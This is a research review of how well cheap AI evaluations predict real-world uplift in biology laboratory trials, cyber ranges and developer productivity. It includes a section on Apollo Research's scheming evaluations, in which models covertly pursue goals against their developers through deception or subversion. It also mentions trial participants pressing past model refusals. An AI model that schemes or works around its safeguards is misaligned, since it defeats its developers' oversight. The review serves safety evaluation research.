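In May 2026, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao replied with a better method in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. It chooses questions that are informative about the total score without repeating each other, and uses a regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. With a tenth of each benchmark's questions, its mean error was 1.5 points for similar models, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. But when they repeated the split between the weakest half and the top 30%, their method's error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample.

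They also held out a whole family of models, such as all of Meta's Llama models, and the error stayed at 1.5 points. A proxy can work well on an unfamiliar family and still fail on a more capable model, so holding out one developer's models is not a substitute for holding out the strongest ones.

The most optimistic result comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about a quarter of all the possible scores, and built BenchPress to predict the rest. For 27 models, they predicted scores using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points with five of the model's own scores and 2.6 points with ten.

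This test resembles a real release more closely than leave-one-out testing does. It is easier than predicting the top 30% from the weakest half, because the models released just before a new one are often nearly as good. But the reported errors are too small, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each score they reveal as a perfect prediction. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten automatically makes almost half the errors zero. They also report medians because a few errors are very large, but those few matter most for a rule-out. Predictions for new models were significantly worse when the tool learned from the oldest third of the models instead of the middle third.

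A developer who wants a cheaper version of an existing benchmark should usually start with a random sample of its questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found that ranking similar models correctly often takes as many as 250 questions, and that with that many, random sampling is about as good as cleverer methods. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a random 5% of one benchmark gave a mean error of 5.1 points, while the errors of the selection methods ranged from 3.9 to 28.4. The same applies to agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cut a test of computer use from 295 tasks to 32 and tested the smaller set on nine models. The best selection method had an error of 4.4 points, random choice 6.0, and another selection method 8.1.

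Testing a random tenth of a benchmark gives a usable estimate of the full result, but a laboratory trial with a tenth of the participants would detect almost nothing. A proxy for a trial therefore has to rely on a relationship fitted across models, an approach that fails for stronger models.

### Apollo Research's precursor tests

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is the clearest unfavourable case, and it concerns tests that evaluators had used. Apollo, an AI evaluation organisation, studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, it built precursor evaluations for reasoning about oneself and tracking what others know, two abilities that scheming seemed to require. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. Each of these gives the model a goal, lets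 it discover a conflict with its developers or users, and records whether it turns to deception or subversion.

Apollo Research later ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones.

To see whether the precursors would have worked as a warning, Apollo Research paired ten thresholds for the precursor score with ten for the scheming score at each level of difficulty. For each of the 100 combinations, it counted the models that passed the scheming threshold but not the precursor one (misses) and those that did the reverse (false alarms). Some combinations had few misses, but often for a trivial reason, such as a scheming threshold as high as 0.85. Many of the more useful combinations had misses. Even the good ones are somewhat suspect, because with 100 combinations and only 22 models, a few will look good by luck.

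Linear predictions were also poor, with a low R². Apollo Research adds that even this R² overstates their accuracy, because the best-predicted subsets could be identified only in hindsight.

The easy versions of the precursors were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Many models, including very capable ones, scored zero on the hard versions. Apollo Research attributes this to the tests depending on a single unexpected insight, such as noticing without any hint that something unusual was happening in the test environment. A model could miss that and still be able to scheme, so a low score could not rule out the ability to scheme. A test with several partial steps, or with hints, would separate the models better.

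Apollo Research calls this a small piece of evidence from a research note, which is less rigorous than a paper, and says both sets of tests could be much improved. It also notes that the scheming tests measure partly what a model can do and partly what it tends to do. Tests of precursor abilities can't be expected to predict a tendency, so the result may be too pessimistic for capabilities such as hacking. But Apollo Research judged the precursor tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible. Direct testing was feasible for scheming, where both sets of tests were short agent tasks, but it is much harder when it requires a laboratory trial.

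### General ability as a rival explanation

General ability alone can produce a strong correlation between two tests. Suppose a proxy and a target each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common. They will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which happens to equal PACE's average rank correlation.

This probably happens often. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explained over 90% of the differences between models on the benchmarks the models had in common. The more important factor was general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks tended to rise with it. Their predictions for a benchmark got no worse when they removed every other benchmark on the same topic, such as all the other mathematics tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 between common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

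Safety tests don't follow this pattern as closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, among 56 benchmarks, those meant to measure the same capability ranked models similarly, while those meant to measure the same safety property, such as refusal or bias, often ranked them differently. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a single factor explained only 47% of the variation across eight safety benchmarks. This may partly explain why PACE, which predicts capabilities, did better than Apollo Research's precursors.

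In Apollo Research's data, the precursors correlated at 0.816 with an index of general ability, while the scheming tests correlated with it at only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. If general ability were the only link between the two sets, they would correlate at 0.816 × 0.412 ≈ 0.34, for an R² of about 0.11. A precursor would have to correlate more strongly than that with the scheming tests before anyone could say it measured something specific to scheming.

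The partial correlation removes the influence of general ability. If P is the proxy, T the target and G general ability, it is

r(PT, given G) = (r_PT − r_PG × r_TG) / √[(1 − r_PG²)(1 − r_TG²)].

If a proxy and its target correlate at 0.85, and each correlates at 0.9 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is only 0.21. Across 14 models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.7, so a back-test of PACE's size could not show whether the proxy measured anything beyond general ability.

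A proxy that mainly tracks general ability may be good enough for ordinary general-purpose models, and a general index could then serve as a cheap trigger for the expensive tests. Such a proxy is less reliable when a model's dangerous capability is out of line with its general ability. A modest model fine-tuned on biology could be more dangerous than its general ability suggests, and the proxy would miss it. A strong model whose developer had removed hazardous material from its training data could set off a false alarm.

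The best check therefore includes models with similar general ability but different results on the target, such as a model before and after specialised training. For example, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an earlier version. A proxy that measured only general ability would probably give the two versions nearly the same score.

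## Checking biology benchmarks against a laboratory trial

SecureBio considers only one uplift trial so far, the Active Site trial of summer 2025, large enough to count as proper laboratory evidence. A single trial cannot show how uplift varies with benchmark scores, but it can test whether a model that beats experts on biology questions makes novices much better at laboratory work, as many people inferred at the time.

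In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025), Lennart Justen ran 27 models on eight benchmarks, and the best models matched or beat experts on several, including one about assembling DNA. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. METR (2026) points out that o3 also outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Because models scored this high, such benchmarks could no longer be used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

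### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and another 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them had four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block hazardous answers), so blocked answers probably don't explain the result. The staff who graded the work didn't know which group it came from.

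The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks within the eight weeks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Making a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills. Four people with models and five without completed all three tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
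| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

Of the tasks, growing cells came closest to showing a clear effect of model access. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (p = 0.025). But this was one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

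### What nine successes can show

The interval for the main outcome is very wide. It is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The standard approximation shows why:

standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

Almost all of this comes from 1/4 and 1/5, so the precision depends almost entirely on the number of successes rather than the number of participants. If two more people had succeeded with models and two fewer without them, the ratio would have been 2.0 instead of 0.79. With ten times as many participants and the same completion rates, the interval would have run from about 0.5 to 1.2.

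Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and their sample was large enough to detect that difference. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

The difference in percentage points, −1.4 with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, is more informative. A developer who would tolerate a rise of up to 10 points could rule out a larger rise for these models, users and tasks, even though the trial can't exclude a doubling of the small baseline rate.

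Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, treating them as examples of one family and allowing for differences in skill between participants. For a new task from the same family, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the analysis was not planned in advance, and much of its information comes from the two tasks that most people could do anyway.

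Multiplying such estimates along a chain of tasks would be a mistake. If success on the three core tasks had been independent, the separate success rates imply that about one person in the internet group would have completed all three, but five did. The difference arose partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt to produce the virus. The rest is probably because the same few capable people did well at everything.

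### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group got through. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 16 of 17.)

The 22 steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few persistent people can therefore produce a lead at every step. An analysis of how far each participant got avoids this problem and gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped. This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than a lead at 21 of 22 independent steps, which would almost never happen by chance.

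The trial also had one official milestone per task, which allows a rough check on whether a shorter trial could use milestones as surrogate endpoints.

| Task | Ratio for reaching the milestone | Ratio for completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.97 | 1.58 |

For two of the four tasks, the milestone was a misleading guide to which group completed the task more often. In assembling DNA, 22 people with models and 18 without reached the milestone, but only 12 with models and 14 without completed the task. Completions were therefore 55% of milestone passes with models and 78% without, the kind of difference that is inconsistent with Prentice's capture condition. In producing the virus, ten people in each group reached the milestone, but 14 with models and nine without completed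 the task. At least four people with models must have completed it without passing the milestone, so a trial that stopped at the milestone would have missed the model group's lead. This mismatch may have arisen because the team lowered the threshold for completion after the trial, before anyone knew who was in which group.

The numbers are small enough for chance to explain all of this. Still, these milestones have not earned the right to replace completion.

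### What forecasters expected

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, is a good measure of how experts and skilled forecasters were using benchmark scores to predict laboratory outcomes.

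| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecast fell between those of the other two groups. The median forecasts for the whole sample imply that models would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, a rise of 15 percentage points. The trial excludes a 15-point rise but doesn't exclude a 2.25-fold increase.

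Virologists were the furthest off, mostly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. Their forecast for the success rate with models was about 35 points too high, but their forecast for the internet group was already 23 points too high. They expected models to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, the smallest ratio of any group in the table. People who disagree about AI uplift may therefore be disagreeing about how hard laboratory work is, which no test of a model can settle. METR considers the baseline for unaided novices one of the trial's most useful results.

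Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. They had also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A drop of this size seems about right for one imprecise trial of models that were already becoming outdated.

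For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median prediction was that 7% of the model group would succeed, and half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. That range reflects how closely the forecasters agreed and understates the uncertainty in the result, because chance alone would typically move the success rate in a group of 77 by about 3 percentage points.

### Where the novices went wrong

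In the first published data, participants seemed to fail mainly at the physical lab work. To assemble DNA, they first had to choose the right materials from a list and then carry out the procedure. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so 44 people seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

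Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, of which the correct ones were only some, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recorded what each person used in their last attempt. For all 77 people in the model group, the results come out as follows:

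| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made workable choices but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded, and 12 (41%) did. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, about two thirds had a plan that could not have worked.

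Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, even though choosing materials is purely computational and so should be where a language model helps most. People with models submitted their first request sooner than people without, but were no quicker to get it right.

If the 31 people with unworkable plans had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. The 32% figure is probably too high, because people who choose correctly are likely to be better at lab work too. The calculation also assumes that the model group gets perfect advice and that the internet group's results stay the same. But it shows how much of the disappointing result could disappear once models stop making these mistakes, as newer ones have begun to do.

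### Three explanations

One explanation for the gap between benchmarks and the trial is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that they needed to see how things are done. The explanation also fits the failure of 17 people who had workable plans.

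However, hands-on skill doesn't explain the pattern across tasks. Growing cells takes a lot of hands-on skill, since people have to avoid contamination and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at this task, and models gave the clearest benefit on it. The models' worst result was on the task with the most computation.

That pattern fits the second explanation, wrong advice, much better. This is puzzling because Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on a benchmark about assembling DNA. The most likely reason is that the benchmark's questions were much easier to answer than the participants' questions. An expert wrote each benchmark question, stating the relevant facts in the right technical terms and listing possible answers. A novice has to work out which facts matter and may leave some out. Rodriguez and colleagues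 report that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models did.

The third explanation is that the models were good enough but participants used them badly. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. METR adds that people may need months to learn how to use a new model or to build tools around it. If so, the trial understates what a practised user could achieve.

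The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but the estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. Heavy users could have had 2.7 times the odds of success of light users, or somewhat lower odds. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped. The loss of confidence seems more consistent with participants getting bad advice than with their failing to ask for advice.

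All three explanations are probably partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If manual skill is the main obstacle, repeating the trial with much better models should show little improvement. If the main obstacle is wrong advice, newer models should help even if their users are no more skilled. If it is poor use of the models, training participants to use them should help even with the old models. A trial with one group on 2025 models, one on current models and one on current models with several days of training could distinguish between these explanations.

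On current evidence, wrong advice seems to be the most important factor in assembling DNA. The forecasters' 7% for a 2026 repeat therefore looks too low, although success in all three core tasks also requires producing the virus, which most people also failed to do.

### Uplift trials at a computer

The novices in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The fourfold improvement in that trial is an odds ratio (4.16). Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

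On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which is better than the expert virologists' average. On a test about human pathogens, they went from 10.4% to 41.3%. On a test of general molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, far below the 49.2% that the best model scored alone. This comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who couldn't know in advance which model was best. Novices with models did as well as the average model on the pathogen test, and they beat the best model by 27.8% to 21.1% on a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam.

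Models made no clear difference on one task, where people scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Uplift depends on what the comparison group already has, and Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method for this task. A model's main benefit might otherwise have been helping people find that paper.

The two trials used the same generation of models, so a difference in models can't explain why only one found a large effect. Much of the benefit must have been lost between answering questions and getting results in a laboratory. One obvious difference is that laboratory work is manual, but a trial in medicine suggests there are others.

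In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, using either one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The task required no manual skill. Participants often gave the models incomplete information, and often failed to pick out the right suggestion when a model made it.

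Participants in both trials worked at a computer, but one trial found a large uplift and the other found none. The best explanation is probably that Zhang and colleagues' participants received a complete question from an expert, which they could pass straight to the model, while Bean and colleagues' participants had to describe the problem in their own words, as a novice does in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also gave people several models and much more time, and some of their novices had experience writing prompts. Their results may therefore be closer to what a determined person could do, while Bean and colleagues' are closer to ordinary use.

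Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants by having a second AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer who used simulated novices in place of real ones would probably overestimate uplift in the same way.

### Experts as users

SecureBio guesses that the first people to cause harm with AI's help will be those who could almost have done it without AI, so novices may not be the users who matter most. People with that much skill can also use a model better, because they can write a precise question and recognise a wrong answer. A benchmark of expert questions might therefore be a better predictor of how much a model helps experts than of how much it helps novices.

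The evidence is thin. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience. They worked on written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old, but the larger gain for experts is at least in the expected direction.

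Trials in which people write plans or answer questions also leave out the laboratory, where much of the benefit to novices seems to have disappeared. They are often very small, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In one of these, Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, written plans scored an average of 63% with the model and 25% without. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to adopt stricter safeguards. The Active Site trial is a reason to be cautious about inferring practical success from such a score, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the two studies tested different tasks and people.

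METR wants researchers to start piloting expert trials in laboratories now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer supervision. Until such trials exist, the novices' results offer little reassurance to a developer who is mainly worried about skilled attackers.

### Correlates of uplift

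SecureBio proposes to connect the two levels of evidence through what it calls correlates of uplift. The term comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is a measurement, such as the amount of antibody in the blood, that predicts whether a vaccinated person will fall ill. Researchers would record in detail how participants in a trial use the models, and then:

1. find the points at which a model's advice made people fail or succeed;
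2. look for benchmark tasks that test the same piece of advice, or write new ones;
3. check whether a model that gives better advice at those points also scores higher on those tasks;
4. check whether differences in score match differences in measured uplift between models.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is close to a first attempt at the early steps. They found a specific mistake with large consequences, and anyone can now test for it in a new model at almost no cost. Such a mistake is a much better basis for a benchmark than an expert's guess about what novices find hard. It also helps explain why scores would be connected to uplift, whereas a correlation alone could reflect general ability.

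The fourth step is the weak point because a model that avoids an old mistake may lead people into a new one later, which only another trial would reveal. Vaccine researchers can also measure antibodies in every participant, while a benchmark score is the same for everyone who uses the model. Whether each participant ended up with a workable plan would be closer to a real correlate of protection, and researchers can record this for people with and without models.

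New benchmarks are moving closer to laboratory work in other ways. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, chosen because the charts and images in scientific papers are cleaner than what people see at the bench. This should help with one part of the problem, reading ambiguous results. But the model still works alone on a problem set by an expert.

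### Measures of task similarity

The other proposal, from Vaccaro and colleagues, is to predict uplift on hazardous tasks from results on harmless tasks with similar features, such as how much manual skill they require.

Such predictions can be badly wrong when people make them by judgement, as the Active Site trial shows. To plan the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated success rates for each core task with and without models.

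| Task | Expected effect of models | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling DNA | +27 points | −3 points |
| Producing a harmless virus | +21 points | +6 points |
| Growing cells | +5 points | +14 points |

The order is exactly reversed. With only three tasks, this would happen by luck one time in six, and the actual effects are also uncertain. Even so, a careful team that had run pilot tests could not tell which of three tasks AI would help with most. Someone predicting uplift on a task that no one is allowed to test has even less evidence.

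A formal measure might do better, but it would need far more tasks. If a dimension has no relation to uplift, a straight line fitted to five tasks will still have an R² of 0.25 on average, which is the minimum that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. They guard against this by requiring the R² to hold for tasks outside the sample. That takes dozens of tasks, which is realistic for tasks done on a computer but not for laboratory work.

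### How many trials a link would need

METR recommends a laboratory trial about every six months, with benchmarks for models released in between. It recommends this only for releases that a developer can reverse. SecureBio thinks "a small number" of well-designed trials could plausibly anchor a much larger programme of cheap tests.

Whether a few trials are enough depends on the claim. One trial was enough to show that a model that beats experts on a benchmark doesn't necessarily give novices a large uplift. A few more could show which mistakes matter and which benchmarks detect them. Using benchmark scores to rule out uplift is harder, because it requires an association between score and uplift across trials, and the noise in each trial hides that association.

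Suppose that the true uplifts of the models in a set of trials have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The Active Site trial's main outcome had a standard error of about 4.3 points. Even a benchmark that tracked true uplift perfectly would then have a correlation with measured uplift of only about

√[5² / (5² + 4.3²)] ≈ 0.76.

With 15 models, the lower confidence limit for that correlation would be around 0.4, well below the 0.85 that the German drug agency asks for. If including very weak and very strong models raises the standard deviation to 10 points, the correlation rises to 0.92 and the lower limit to 0.77. Doubling each group as well, to about 150 people, raises the limit to about 0.87.

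Linking benchmark scores to trial results well enough to rule out dangerous capabilities would therefore take about five trials, each with about 600 participants and comparing three models with one control group. At METR's pace, that would take more than two years. This estimate is for a perfect benchmark, so a real one would need more.

A trial that stops before the laboratory would be a cheaper intermediate test. Novices, with or without a model, would get a goal and an inventory and have to produce a plan in their own words for experts to check. In the Active Site trial, nobody could assemble the DNA without making workable choices, so a model that doesn't raise the share of people who make them can help only by improving their work at the bench. Whether it does so would need separate evidence, since models may have improved bench work in growing cells.

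## Checking cyber and coding benchmarks against more realistic tests

Cyber and coding benchmarks are easier to check than biology benchmarks, because most of the realistic tests also run on a computer. A tester can try every new model on the same practice network, but can't put a new group of novices through eight weeks of laboratory work each time. In the checks so far, coding benchmarks have mostly overstated how useful models are, while cyber tests have repeatedly understated what models could do, and the errors have been large in both directions.

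### From puzzles to real networks

The cheapest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The model has to exploit a deliberate flaw in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which can be checked automatically. More realistic tests each cover something the puzzles miss, but they also have gaps.

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | A clear result on one skill | Long sequences, other machines, defenders |
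| Simulated network (cyber range) | Dozens of linked steps across several machines | Defenders, everyday network activity, any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Human trial | The skill and persistence of real users | Usually defenders, and users with months of practice |
| Real software | Flaws that nobody planted | A representative set of targets, and easy repetition |

Models that score similarly on cyber puzzles can perform differently when attacking simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved over 85% of one set of easier puzzles, a result that UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* describes as broadly comparable to those of other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a clearer difference on its 20-hour range, a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview completed an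 average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Long sequences magnify small differences in reliability. If the 32 steps were independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would finish 27% of its attempts, and one that succeeded 99% of the time would finish 72%. With a few dozen puzzles, an evaluator could hardly tell these two models apart.

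The same arithmetic doesn't work for puzzle scores, though. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which would imply about a 1 in 24,000 chance of completing all 32 steps of the range. It succeeded far more often than that, presumably because most steps in the range are easier than an expert puzzle and the model can retry a step that fails.

Ranges can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering security alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended ranges, and proposes adding AI defenders that respond during the attack. Such defenders make the test more realistic, but the attacker's score depends on how good they are. Testers would need a fixed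 defender to compare results over time and an up-to-date one to judge current risk.

There is some evidence that skills measured on cyber ranges carry over to real systems. In one AISI experiment, a frontier model found, for under £150, a real configuration error that took five linked steps to exploit. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### The RAND cyber trial

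AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete simulated attack.

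On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This is only weak evidence that AI helps novices more, because the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 to 30 points even if everyone attempted that chain and half of them were novices. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant.

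AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but helped them less with carrying out later steps. An early milestone would therefore have been a poor surrogate endpoint, because it would have overstated AI's effect on complete attacks.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparisons are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make the AI group look slower.

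The models' safeguards may have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI had a query refused, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much models help when their safeguards are on. This is relevant to deciding whether to release a hosted model, but it may understate what people could do with a model that has no safeguards.

Puzzle scores would have predicted the failures on the harder chains reasonably well. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period, could solve puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes with 80% reliability, on a small token budget. A model at that level seemed unlikely to help a novice complete a full attack. In the biology trial, by contrast, models had beaten experts on the benchmarks. Still, a single puzzle score per model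 could not have predicted which users would benefit most, or that the benefit would come early in the chain.

The trial's results were out of date before RAND published them in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges for Claude Code, an agent that can run software by itself, using Anthropic's 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

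The retest used newer models than the trial and replaced a person consulting a chatbot with an agent. Running the 2025 models as agents would show how much each change contributed. If the agent software accounts for most of the difference, the human trial understated what people could already do with the models it tested.

When an agent can do the whole task, the user's skill matters much less, so the model's own score may be a better guide to what a novice could achieve than a trial in which novices use a chatbot. Testers still have to keep the runs separate. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left in the target system, which made its task easier.

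### Cyber scores that were too low

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, partly so that it can compare new models with old ones. It also uses simple agent software, and says both choices understate what models can do. Under the token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles every time. Without the limit, it solved all six every time. Six puzzles are too few to show where such a model would begin to fail.

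More realistic tests can still have this problem. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and finished the corporate range in six of ten, up from three.

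Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the apparent improvement on the corporate range could be chance. The first success on Cooling Tower matters more for ruling out a capability, because anyone who had taken the earlier failures as evidence that Mythos Preview lacked the capability would have been wrong about a later version with the same name.

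### Developer speed as a proxy for faster AI research

Developers also test whether models can speed up AI research, which could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Nobody can randomly assign whole AI companies to work with or without AI, so researchers measure parts of the work, most often programming.

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Developers expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

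The 95% interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. The trial covered experts working on code they knew well, where AI could probably help least. Still, leading models of the time could solve about half the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. Few people would have guessed from that score that AI could slow anyone down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the original trial (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without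 AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If such tasks made up a tenth of a developer's work, measured in hours without AI, and AI saved 4% of the time on the rest, the true saving would be about 13%, or about three times the measured figure. The bias from leaving out such tasks grows as models improve, so this expensive test becomes less reliable when its result matters most.

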